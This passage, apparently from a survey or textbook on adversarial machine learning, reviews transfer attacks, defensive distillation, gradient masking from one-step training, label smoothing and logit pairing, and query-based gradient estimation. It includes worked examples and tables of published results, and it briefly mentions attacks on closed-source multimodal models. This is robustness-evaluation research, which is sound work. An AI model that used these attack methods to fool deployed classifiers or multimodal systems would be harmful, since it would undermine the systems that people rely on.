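At an attack budget of 0.3, the network trained at 0.15 was almost four times as vulnerable to examples from the substitute as to examples from its own gradient. Its gradient evidently did not lead to some adversarial examples that existed within the budget. The network trained at 0.3 showed no such gap. Both attacks failed against it at a budget of 0.3, and at 0.4 the attack using its own gradient was stronger, as expected if that gradient was informative.

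Papernot and colleagues concluded that robustness to very small perturbations is a form of gradient masking, which a substitute can get around, whereas robustness to larger ones stops the black-box attack. The results for the network trained at 0.3 show only that a single FGSM step of 0.3, computed on an undefended substitute, rarely fools a network trained on single FGSM steps of the same size. The substitute misclassified 93.55% of its own examples, so the attack did work on the model it came from. But the researchers did not try an attack with several steps or an adversarially trained substitute. Either might have found adversarial examples that FGSM missed, so the 1.31% success rate is a lower limit on what a transfer attack could achieve.

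### High-confidence examples

A substitute's decision boundary rarely coincides with the target's, so an example that barely fools the substitute may not fool the target. In the cat-dog example, the home-made substitute has logits 3x₁ and 3x₂. If an attacker starts at (0.6, 0.5), darkens the first pixel and brightens the second by the same amount, the substitute's label changes to dog once each pixel has changed by 0.05. The target's label changes only after about 0.067. At (0.54, 0.56), the substitute outputs dog but the target still outputs cat, while at (0.5, 0.6) both output dog. An attacker who can't see the target should therefore continue past the point where the substitute's label changes.

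Carlini and Wagner built this into their attack with a parameter κ, which they call confidence. They lowered the minimum of their margin loss from zero to −κ:

max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, −κ)

so that the attack keeps working until class t leads by κ. In the two-pixel example, dog has to lead by 0.1 on the substitute before the target's label changes too.

They first tested transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data. The success rate rose steadily with κ and reached nearly 100% at about κ = 20. They then distilled the second network at T = 100, and success reached 100% only at κ = 40. The attacker did not query the distilled network while crafting the examples, but the source network shared the target's architecture and kind of data.

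Distillation therefore made the transfer attack somewhat harder. A higher κ requires a larger change to the image, and the test did not limit the size of that change. A lead of 40 is very large compared with an ordinary MNIST network's usual logits, so it probably takes a far larger change than the minimal attacks needed. The result shows that adversarial examples transfer to distilled networks, but not that they do so within a particular limit on the size of the change.

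Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone proposing a defence test it by crafting high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended model and showing that they don't fool the defended one. If they do fool it, an attacker can craft examples on the undefended model, which is easier to attack, and use them against the defended one. A defence that fails this test is broken at the perturbation size used, but one that passes may still be weak, since the source model may have been unsuitable.

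### A 2017 claim that distilled networks held out

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*, wrote that distilled networks withstood all published black-box attacks. By a black-box attacker they meant someone who works from the target's output probabilities, and saturated probabilities do hinder such an attacker. But the general claim was already false. Papernot and colleagues had fooled distilled networks using only labels, and the paper by Carlini and Wagner that Liu and colleagues used as their main comparison includes the transfer test with κ.

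Liu and colleagues' own attack computes the difference between logits from exact probabilities. This works because the softmax divides every class by the same sum, so log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ. On a distilled network, some probabilities round to zero and their logarithms become infinite, so the attack adds a tiny constant to every probability and random noise to the image at each step. At T = 5, the noise raised the success rate from about 20% to over 85%, but at T = 100 the rate stayed at roughly a third or less.

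This may not have been a black-box attack, because it minimises the loss with Adam, an optimiser that needs gradients, and the paper describes no way of estimating them from queries.

The more informative experiment took examples crafted on a distilled network at one temperature and submitted them to networks distilled at others. These are some of the success rates that Liu and colleagues report:

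| Crafted at | Tested at T = 5 | Tested at T = 50 | Tested at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 5 | 86.6% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| T = 20 | 46.6% | 44.4% | 46.6% |
| T = 100 | 26.6% | 26.6% | 26.6% |

The success rate depends heavily on where the attacker crafted the examples and very little on which network received them. If a higher temperature made a network more robust, the rates would fall sharply from left to right. They fall from top to bottom instead, so the temperature mainly obstructs the search for adversarial examples. (All the published rates are consistent with only 90 attempts each, so small differences between them mean little.)

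Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this method, which they call a bypass attack, isn't strictly black-box, because the attacker needs a second network with a low temperature. They suggest that a company might have released one earlier. But an attacker can also train a network from scratch, and Carlini and Wagner's transfer test shows that this network doesn't have to be distilled.

### Distillation with an outlier class

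In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that their original defence had failed against both substitutes and attacks on the logits. They proposed a repaired version that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout, which removes the source of the oversized logits. The second network gets an extra "outlier" class for suspicious inputs, and learns from the first network's uncertainty when to use it.

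To measure that uncertainty, the defender runs the first network repeatedly with dropout, which disables a random selection of its neurons on each run. If the logits vary a lot between runs, the network is unsure about the image. The training label for an image with variance σ is then

correct class: 1 − α · σ/σₘₐₓ  outlier class: α · σ/σₘₐₓ

where σₘₐₓ is the largest variance in the data. With α = 0.9, the setting that Papernot and McDaniel chose, an image with a third of the maximum variance gets 0.7 for its correct class and 0.3 for the outlier class. An extra term in the training loss is meant to protect against smaller perturbations.

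On MNIST, the defended network's accuracy was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% without the defence, and it flagged fewer than 1% of unaltered images as outliers. Attackers with full access fooled an undefended network more than 90% of the time with each of three methods: a fast gradient attack, JSMA, and Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack. The defended network handled a large share of the fast gradient and JSMA examples correctly when the L2 change was below 4. Carlini and Wagner's attack still succeeded when κ was between 2 and 2.5.

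For the black-box test, Papernot and McDaniel crafted adversarial examples on substitute models with the same architecture and training data as the target, some defended and some not. These attacks did about as well as the direct ones. Papernot and McDaniel took this as evidence that the new version doesn't mask gradients.

That inference is reasonable, but each type of surrogate has a weakness as a test. An undefended surrogate has no outlier class, so the attacker can't craft examples that avoid it. The defended network flagged slightly more of the transferred examples as outliers than of the direct ones. A defended surrogate has the outlier class, but if the defence did mask gradients, it would mask them in the surrogate too. Papernot and McDaniel call the evaluation preliminary and note that it covers only MNIST.

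### Why examples transfer

Two networks whose gradients have the same signs produce the same FGSM example. Papernot and colleagues used the 10,000 MNIST test images to test whether the gradient signs of their substitutes were independent of their target's. Independent signs should give a test statistic near 729, and a pair of random sign matrices gave 596. For the substitutes and the target, the statistic was between 61,403 and 88,813. Agreement was highest in the centre of the image, where the digits are, and it increased as the substitute's training progressed.

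The statistic rules out independence but doesn't predict how well an attack will transfer. The substitute that copied the target's architecture had the lowest score, yet its examples transferred best. Counting the pixels where a substitute's signs agreed with the target's was simpler and matched the results better, since the substitutes whose examples transferred less well also agreed on fewer pixels.

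An attack can transfer even when many of the substitute's gradient signs differ from the target's. Suppose a linear target has weights of equal size, and the substitute has the right sign for a share a of the pixels. Changes to those pixels lower the target's margin and changes to the others raise it, so the attack achieves 2a − 1 of the full effect. That is a fifth at 60% agreement, and zero on average for random signs. On a 32 by 32 colour image, where FGSM on the target itself would shift the gap between two logits by 4.8, an attack using a substitute with 60% of the signs right would shift it by almost 1.

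Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, give a more general account. They measure transfer by how much an example crafted on the surrogate raises the target's loss. For a small L2 perturbation of size ε, the increase is approximately

Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos θ

where ∇ℓ is the target's input gradient and θ is the angle between it and the surrogate's. An attacker with the target's weights has θ = 0 and gets the full ε‖∇ℓ‖. In the cat-dog example, the target's gradient points along (−4, 2) and the substitute's along (−3, 3). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.95, so the substitute loses only about 5% of the effect.

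Demontis and colleagues tested this on handwritten 8s and 9s, with models ranging from linear classifiers to neural networks. They trained the surrogates and targets on different images and did not query the targets. Surrogates whose gradients aligned better with the target's produced perturbations closer to those of a white-box attack, and these perturbations achieved a larger share of that attack's effect on the target.

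The formula also shows that if a target's ‖∇ℓ‖ is small, no surrogate can raise its loss much, however well aligned the surrogate is. In the experiments, strongly regularised targets (trained with a strong penalty that favours simpler functions) had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under attack than weakly regularised ones of the same type. Demontis and colleagues caution that gradient sizes can't be compared across learning algorithms.

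This formula does not support defensive distillation, even though distillation makes gradients extremely small. The formula assumes that the loss is linear over the whole perturbation, and saturation breaks that assumption. When the cat-dog logits are multiplied by 100, the formula predicts no increase in loss, but the actual loss at (0.5, 0.6) is 20.

A smoother surrogate helps the attacker. A complicated model can have many small bumps in its loss that depend on its particular training data, and a gradient attack may stop on one that the target doesn't share. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks on simpler surrogates transferred better on average, even with only a fifth of the training data, though they needed larger perturbations. In some of their experiments with poisoned training data, the attack did more harm when they optimised it on a surrogate than on the target itself. They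 attribute this to a smoother surrogate helping the attack avoid obstacles such as obfuscated gradients.

A target with no gradients at all can also be vulnerable. Random forests have none because they combine many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Adversarial examples made on most of the other models fooled them with small changes to the digits. One tree labelled an image an 8 if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Random forests resisted much better in a second experiment, on Android malware. The attack could alter only a few features of each program, so it was unlikely to affect every tree.

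### The choice of substitute in recent work

Recent attacks try to keep the part of a surrogate's gradient that other models share. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which attacks commercial models that take both images and text, treats the gradient as a mixture of this shared component and one peculiar to the surrogate. It locates the peculiar component mostly in high frequencies, meaning fine variation from pixel to pixel, and notes that repeated sign steps accumulate it. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) attacks the same kind of model and proves that its matching method beats a simpler one after a single step. The proof requires the target's objective to be differentiable, with a gradient that changes at a bounded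 rate. A target that rounds its pixels doesn't meet this condition, although the attack might still work on it.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) report the largest comparison for defended image classifiers in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They ran nine attacks using 181 models, with perturbation budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The attacks worked best when surrogate and target were either both defended or both undefended. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, undefended surrogates reduced accuracy by 49.20 percentage points more than the best defended surrogate did. Against defended models, even the least effective defended surrogate beat the undefended ones by 4.61 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.71 on ImageNet.

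Those last differences look small, but they can be large relative to the little damage that undefended surrogates do to defended models. Fenaux and colleagues calculate that testing only with undefended surrogates can understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73. The 1.31% that Papernot and colleagues measured for their adversarially trained network may therefore be too low, since their substitute was undefended. The factor comes from other models and data, though, so it would be wrong to multiply the two numbers. Fenaux and colleagues also conclude that a defender can benefit from not disclosing whether a model has a defence. This makes it harder for an attacker to choose a surrogate, but it does not correct the model's errors.

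*Defense That Attacks* (2025) instead recommends adversarially trained surrogates when the target is unknown. It reports that their perturbations work across many types of model because these surrogates rely on more general image features. It also acknowledges that attacks from ordinary surrogates can transfer well between close relatives, such as from a smaller to a larger version of the same network. The recommendation is hard to reconcile with the 49-point advantage that Fenaux and colleagues found for undefended surrogates against undefended targets. The strength of the surrogates' adversarial training and the choice of attack may explain some of the difference. A careful tester would use both kinds of surrogate.

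*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) recommends using a defended surrogate whose output depends on a compact set of pixels, because related defences tend to remain sensitive to those same pixels. If the surrogate responds to many pixels, the attacker may alter ones that the target smooths over or ignores, which wastes much of the perturbation.

The similarities between models that matter for transfer also depend on the attack. For detectors that classify images as real or machine-made, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that a shared underlying network mattered more for one attack, and shared pretraining and training data for another. A low success rate from a single substitute may therefore reflect a poor match rather than a robust target. Testers need to try other substitutes and other attacks before treating the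 failure as strong evidence of robustness.

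## Training methods that hide gradients by accident

Papernot and colleagues found that an MNIST network trained on weak adversarial examples was more vulnerable to examples crafted on a substitute model than to examples crafted on the network itself. The training alone produced this effect, since nothing had been added to the network to obstruct gradients. The same effect has occurred on larger datasets and with training methods that don't use adversarial examples.

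### How one-step training can go wrong

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because it needs new adversarial examples for every batch of images. PGD needs a forward and backward pass through the network for each of its steps, while FGSM needs only one. Kurakin and colleagues therefore used a one-step attack when they adversarially trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The trained network resisted one-step attacks but not multi-step ones. Since multi-step examples rarely transferred between models in their tests, they concluded that the network should also be safe from black-box attackers.

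Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that this conclusion was wrong. In principle, adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst image within the budget. One-step training lowers the loss on whichever image FGSM produces:

minimise over θ the average of L(x_FGSM, y)

The parameters θ affect this loss by determining both how the network classifies x_FGSM and which image FGSM produces. The network can therefore reach a low loss either by classifying every image within the budget correctly or by having a gradient that leads FGSM to a harmless image.

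Suppose an image has one pixel that matters, the attacker may change it by up to 0.1, and a change of d gives the correct class a margin of

m(d) = 0.4 + 6d

FGSM darkens the pixel by 0.1, the margin falls to −0.2, and the label changes. Now let training add a small ripple:

m(d) = 0.4 + 6d − 0.05 · sin(200d)

The ripple never changes the margin by more than 0.05, but it changes the slope at d = 0 from 6 to −4. FGSM now brightens the pixel and reaches a margin of 0.95, so the training loss is low. At d = −0.1 the margin is still about −0.15, so the network gives the wrong label.

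Gomes found a similar shape in real networks with masked gradients. Along the gradient direction, the loss rose sharply right next to the image and then quickly fell.

Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect on Inception v3 with the one-step attack used in its adversarial training, which steps towards the least likely class. This attack raised the loss about 19% as much as a multi-step attack did on the ordinary network, but only 7% as much on the adversarially trained one. The loss surface around the images had become more curved, so the gradient at an image was a poor guide to the loss further away. The surface had not become flat, since the average gradient had grown from 0.10 to 0.17.

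### Direct, transferred and random-start attacks

These are the error rates Tramèr and colleagues report for one-step attacks, with a budget of 16/256 on ImageNet and 0.3 on MNIST. The transferred attack is the strongest of those crafted on other networks.

| Network | Direct | Transferred | Direct, after a random step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 43.8% | 80.0% |
| Inception v3, one-step training | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% |
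| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 38.0% | 56.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step training | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% |
| MNIST network, ordinary | 81.8% | 59.4% | 81.8% |
| MNIST network, one-step training | 3.7% | 29.3% | 17.1% |

On the ordinary networks, the direct attack causes more errors than the transferred one, as expected. One-step training reverses this. The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassifies 22.0% of unaltered images. The direct attack raises that error rate by less than 5 percentage points, while the transferred attack raises it by about 14. Training reduced the error rate on transferred examples from 43.8% to 36.3%, a much smaller improvement than the direct attack suggested.

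The last column comes from an attack that moves away from the image before it computes the gradient. It first shifts every pixel up or down at random by α and then spends the rest of the budget on an ordinary sign step:

x' = x + α · sign(random noise)
x_adv = x' + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x', y))

With the rippled margin and α = 0.05, the slope at both starting points has the right sign again. If the random step darkened the pixel, the attack continues to d = −0.1 and succeeds. If it brightened the pixel, the attack only returns it to its original value. In an image with many thousands of values, roughly half therefore move by the full budget and the rest don't move at all. Even so, the attack raised the error rate on the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%.

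For that network, a random step followed by a gradient step even beat two gradient steps, which reached 58.3%. On Inception ResNet v2, the two-step gradient attack remained slightly better. The random start mainly helps an attacker who has the weights, because the examples it produces transfer less well than ordinary one-step examples.

Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network this way until it classified over 90% of random-start examples correctly, but it classified only 18.0% correctly under a 20-step PGD attack.

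One of the MNIST networks mostly avoided gradient masking. It randomly dropped some input pixels during training, which probably made the adversarial examples more varied and so harder to neutralise with one particular ripple in the loss. Its error rates were 11.6% under the direct attack and 8.9% under the strongest transferred attack. Dropping pixels in the same way helped other architectures little.

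### Training on other networks' examples

Ensemble adversarial training generates some of its adversarial examples from other, already trained networks. The network in training can't change the gradients of those networks, so it can lower its loss on their examples only by classifying them correctly. Tramèr and colleagues replaced half of each batch with one-step adversarial examples, alternately generated from the network in training and from the fixed networks.

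They then attacked the trained models with examples from networks not used in the training, using both one-step and multi-step methods. For an ordinary Inception ResNet v2, the worst of these attacks produced an error rate of 44.4%. One-step training lowered it to 34.5% and ensemble training to 27.0%, compared with 20.2% on unaltered images. For Inception v3, the worst rate fell from 40.8% with one-step training to about 34% with ensemble training. The results on MNIST were less consistent. For a network without convolutional layers, the error rate rose from 32.5% to 38.6% with one extra source of examples, but fell to 29.8% with three.

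The defence works only against attackers who don't have the network's weights. Multi-step and random-start attacks that used the network's own gradient were about as effective as they had been after plain one-step training.

A theorem in the same paper bounds the error under a future black-box attack, but only if that attack is not much stronger on average than the ones used in training. The bound therefore does not cover much stronger attacks, which a defender should worry about most. FGSM produced the strongest transferred examples in these experiments because multi-step examples transferred poorly. A multi-step method that transferred better could push the error above 27%. Tramèr and colleagues also did not test attacks that query the target. They point out that an attacker who sees the model's confidence could estimate its gradient after a random step and then use the random-start attack,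 which the defence does not stop.

A 2017 competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference was a harder test of the defence. Entrants submitted attacks that could not query the defended models, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on an easy part of ImageNet. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries in the first development round, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. Its developers then published the weights, so later attackers could craft examples on the network itself. Most of the final defences built on this network.

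Average accuracy hid large differences between attacks. The winner of the final round, which first removed noise from each image, also averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The highest worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from an entry that randomly altered each image before passing it to the published network. Because the random changes were a second layer of defence, this result doesn't show how the ensemble-trained network would have done alone. Even with that help, the strongest attack fooled the entry on almost half of the images, compared with an average of about one in twenty in the first round.

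### Smoothed labels and small logit gaps

Label smoothing began as a way to stop classifiers from becoming overconfident. In ordinary training, the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing mixes this target with an even distribution over all K classes:

smoothed target = (1 − α) · original target + α/K

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. With α = 0.9, these become 0.19 and 0.09.

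This limits how far apart the logits can grow. With the original targets, a larger gap between the correct logit and the rest always lowers the loss a little further. With smoothed targets, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, show that the loss gains a term that grows with the gap. If all the wrong classes have the same logit, the two effects balance when the gap equals

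ln(K/α − K + 1)

For ten classes this is about 4.5 at α = 0.1 and 0.75 at α = 0.9. The trained networks came close to these values. Their logits ranged from about −5 to 15 without smoothing, from −0.55 to 4.5 at α = 0.1, and from −0.08 to 0.7 at α = 0.9. Defensive distillation instead produces very large logits.

A small gap doesn't bring robustness. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, estimate the smallest L∞ change that turns class y into another class j as

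ε ≈ (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁

The numerator is the logit gap, and the denominator measures how fast an attacker can close it. Shrinking all the logits by the same factor leaves this ratio unchanged, so label smoothing helps only if the gradients shrink by a larger factor than the gap. In their MNIST experiments, smoothing alone sharply reduced both the gap and the gradients, and the estimated robustness fell slightly.

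Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed three related methods in 2018. Logit squeezing adds a penalty for large logits to the training loss. Clean logit pairing penalises the difference between the logits of two randomly chosen training images, even if they belong to different classes. Adversarial logit pairing does the same for an image and its adversarial version.

Only adversarial logit pairing has an obvious connection to robustness, and part of its effect may also come from squeezing the logits. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) points out that the penalty depends on the scale of the logits. Because the penalty uses squared differences, halving every logit cuts it to a quarter without changing any predicted label. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, calls it surprising that pairing unrelated images raised measured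 robustness.

### Longer attacks and more starting points

Kannan and colleagues claimed that adversarial logit pairing achieved 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the published network in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* and measured 0.6% accuracy. Their attack made the network predict the target class 98.6% of the time.

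They used an existing attack, PGD, with more steps. Raising the number of steps from the default of 20 to 100 already lowered the accuracy considerably, and their final tests used up to 1,000. The loss around the images was bumpier than in an undefended network, so the attack took longer, but with this many steps it succeeded about as often on both. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the published network but replied that their own figures came from other models, which they had not released. The 0.6% therefore applies only to the published network and doesn't directly refute the original measurement.

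Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained networks with all three methods. Besides PGD they used SPSA, a score-based attack that estimates the gradient by comparing losses at random points near the image. They also ran PGD with steps twenty times as large as the default, and repeated it from 10,000 random starting points per image. These are the accuracies on MNIST at a budget of 0.3:

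| Training | Default PGD | SPSA | Larger, more steps | The same, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 44.8% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 54.1% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 94.4% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Multi-step adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Clean pairing and logit squeezing left almost every image with a misclassified neighbour but made it hard to find. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to it. SPSA, which never uses the network's gradient, did better than default PGD against both methods. It still greatly overestimated their accuracy under attack, because a bumpy loss also makes slopes estimated from the network's scores unreliable. Testing with SPSA alone would have put logit squeezing's accuracy at 54% instead of 5%.

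Adversarial logit pairing resisted attacks on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it kept 10.7% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 16/255, compared with 6.7% for multi-step adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the accuracy of a network released by Kannan and colleagues fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Adding the pairing term to full adversarial training on that dataset raised accuracy under attack by 0.2 percentage points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether these small gains were real or another effect of a distorted loss.

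### Label smoothing under transferred attacks

Goibert (2019) reported in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* that label smoothing generally improves robustness to several attacks, including FGSM and Carlini and Wagner's. A year later, Fu and colleagues obtained seemingly even better results. Under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, a CIFAR-10 network trained with label smoothing (α = 0.9) had an accuracy of about 75%, compared with 51% for a multi-step adversarially trained network and 0% for an ordinary one.

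Switching to the margin loss, which breaks defensive distillation, barely changed the accuracy, leaving it at 74%. Saturation therefore can't be the explanation, and the small logits already made it unlikely. Oddly, the smoothed network's accuracy also rose from 64% to 75% when PGD took 20 small steps instead of 10 larger ones. Small steps seem to leave the attack stuck near its starting point.

The choice of starting point made the largest difference. An attack that restarts from points chosen to produce varied logits reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to 0.15%, while the adversarially trained network kept 49%. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to 6.9%. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack left it with 38% accuracy when the attack started at the original image and 8% when it started at an all-black image.

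An attacker without the weights doesn't need any of these refinements. Fu and colleagues crafted examples on a normally trained network and submitted them to the smoothed one. The smoothed network's accuracy was 50.31% under transferred FGSM, 9.23% under Carlini and Wagner's attack and 8.15% under PGD. The same kind of attack succeeded on more than nine tenths of the images when it used the other network's gradient, after failing on three quarters of them with the smoothed network's own.

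The adversarially trained network kept 85% accuracy under transferred PGD but only about 49% under the strongest direct attacks, so Fu and colleagues overstate the case when they describe it as completely unharmed. Fenaux and colleagues found that undefended surrogates are a poor test of defended models, but PGD transferred from the undefended surrogate still broke label smoothing.

It remains unclear why smoothing spoils the gradient. Fu and colleagues suggest that it changes the gradient's direction and leaves attacks in poor local solutions, but they acknowledge that they didn't find the cause. They also mention Jiang and colleagues' explanation that one term of the margin loss dominates the gradient and pushes the attack in the wrong direction, but they consider this too categorical.

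Later work has tried label smoothing in other forms. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) applied it to the extra, automatically labelled images in an adversarial training set and found that it reduced robust accuracy. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) tested a negative α, which raises the target for the correct class above 1 and lowers the others below 0. In almost every case, untargeted attacks succeeded much less often against these networks than against ordinary or positively smoothed ones. But negative smoothing, like defensive distillation, pushes logits apart, so saturation could account for the result unless attacks on the logits or from a substitute model also fail.

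### Adding noise during training

Shafahi and colleagues make the best case for these methods. They agree that smoothing and squeezing can reduce robustness when used alone, but claim that with Gaussian noise added to the training images, these methods can replace adversarial training and take less compute. On CIFAR-10, one squeezed network was 52.55% accurate under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.84% for an adversarially trained one. Under transferred attacks, their best smoothed network was about 73% accurate, compared with about 64% for an adversarially trained one.

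Their MNIST results allow a test of what smoothing itself contributes, because they include noise without smoothing. These are the accuracies at a budget of 0.3, with α = 0.2 for smoothing and a standard deviation of 0.5 for the noise:

| Training | PGD on the network itself | PGD from an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing only | 0.00% | 29.33% |
| Noise only | 11.75% | 89.71% |
| Smoothing and noise | 76.81% | 89.50% |
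| Multi-step adversarial training | 93.20% | 96.81% |

Once noise is present, smoothing adds 65 percentage points against the direct attack and nothing against the transferred one. If smoothing had moved the decision boundary much further from the images, one would expect at least some improvement in both columns. The pattern suggests that smoothing mostly obstructs the direct attack. (The noise-only network also shows how little a failed transfer attack can prove. It withstood transferred examples almost 90% of the time, yet direct PGD broke it on most images.)

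The tests by Mosbach and colleagues strengthen this suspicion, because their squeezed networks were also trained on noisy images. One of their MNIST networks used the same noise level and penalty weight as one of Shafahi and colleagues' networks, and its accuracy under default PGD was nearly the same, 70.6% compared with 72.44%. Its accuracy fell to 5.0% when PGD was run with many restarts, and the accuracy of Shafahi and colleagues' network would probably have fallen similarly.

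The evidence on CIFAR-10 is less clear. Shafahi and colleagues tested one squeezed network against stronger attacks, and its accuracy fell from 52.30% to 49.86% with nine restarts and to 40.94% with 1,000 steps. They acknowledge that the adversarially trained network is more robust under such long attacks. They still count the better black-box results as an advantage, but the comparison favours their networks because the surrogate was adversarially trained, so it probably resembled the adversarially trained target more closely than it did the smoothed and squeezed ones.

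### Why multi-step training holds up better

Gomes compared several kinds of training on CIFAR-10, including Jacobian regularisation, a form of input-gradient regularisation. The strongest test was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes two improved versions of PGD and one black-box attack. All the attacks in this table had a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
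|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM at 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM at 8/255 | 67.0% | 33.5% | 27.5% | 40% | 26.0% |
| FGSM at 8/255, failed run | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 2% | 0.0% |
| PGD at 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39% | 27.5% |
| Jacobian regularisation, strongest setting | 63.5% | 18.5% | 13.0% | 22% | 10.0% |

The network trained on FGSM at 16/255 classified attacked images better than unaltered ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about that label, and a network can learn to use it. Tramèr and colleagues call this label leaking. In their MNIST training, they avoided it by giving FGSM the network's predicted label instead.

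Training with FGSM doesn't always fail. At 8/255, one FGSM-trained network was almost as robust as the PGD-trained one, while another had no robustness under AutoAttack. This sudden collapse is known as catastrophic overfitting. A developer who looked only at FGSM accuracy would have chosen the collapsed network, because it scored 73.0% and the robust one scored 33.5%.

PGD training is harder to fool in this way. A ripple at the original image is enough to misdirect FGSM, but misdirecting PGD at every step would require ripples along every path the attack might take. Classifying the whole neighbourhood correctly is then an easier way to lower the loss. Shafahi and colleagues found that multi-step training shrank both the logit gap and the gradients, but it shrank the gradients far more, so an attacker needed a larger change to close the gap. This also protects against black-box attacks, because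 the attacker needs that larger change regardless of how they search for it.

Jacobian regularisation penalises large gradients. Multiplying the logits by 100 also multiplies their derivatives by 100, so the penalty discourages the saturation that occurs in distilled networks. A network could lower the penalty by shrinking all its logits, but this would reduce its confidence in the correct class and raise the ordinary part of the loss. To keep both the penalty and the ordinary loss low, it has to reduce the gradients relative to the gap between logits. Label smoothing sets a target for that gap but does not limit the gradients.

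But the penalty applies only at the training images, which may be why the gain is modest. At its strongest setting, the regularised network had 10.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0% for undefended networks and 27.5% for the PGD-trained network. The PGD-trained network was also slightly more accurate on unaltered images. The percentages are consistent with tests on only 100 or 200 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

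Other methods in the same comparison passed the black-box test but were less robust than they appeared. Adversarial Interpolation, for example, had an accuracy of 73.5% under PGD and 73% under SPSA, a gradient-free attack, so there was no sign of masking. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.0%.

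## Non-differentiable and ensemble defences under estimated gradients

One-step training and label smoothing produce networks whose gradients an attacker can compute but gains little by following. Other defences add a step that has no useful derivative, or combine many predictions in a way that keeps changing the gradient's direction. An attacker can get around these defences by estimating the gradient from the model's scores, or by computing it with a smooth replacement for the step that lacks a useful derivative. Most of the defences that researchers attacked in these ways lost nearly all their accuracy, although several had looked strong under transfer attacks.

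### Estimating a gradient from scores

The simplest way to estimate a gradient is to nudge each input value up and down in turn, which takes 536,406 queries for a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels.

Two related methods change all the values at once, in a random direction v, and average n measurements:

g = (1/n) · Σᵢ [f(x + δvᵢ) − f(x − δvᵢ)] / (2δ) · vᵢ

Here f is the score or loss that the attacker wants to change, and δ is the step size. In natural evolution strategies (NES), which *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) uses for attacks, each entry of v comes from a normal distribution. In simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), each entry is randomly +1 or −1. The attacker then moves the image according to the estimate and pulls it back within the budget, as in PGD.

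The margin of the cat-dog classifier is f(x) = 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1, and its exact gradient is (4, −2). Suppose an attacker sees only the value of f, starts at (0.6, 0.5) and uses δ = 0.1.

- For v = (1, 1), the queries at (0.7, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.4) return 0.6 and 0.2. The slope in this direction is 0.4/0.2 = 2, so the estimate is (2, 2).
- For v = (1, −1), the queries at (0.7, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.6) return 1.0 and −0.2. The slope is 6, so the estimate is (6, −6).

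The two estimates average to (4, −2), which is the exact gradient. The first estimate alone has the wrong sign for the second pixel, because it assigns to each pixel the change that both pixels produced together. It would still have been useful, since darkening both pixels by 0.1 lowers the margin from 0.4 to 0.2.

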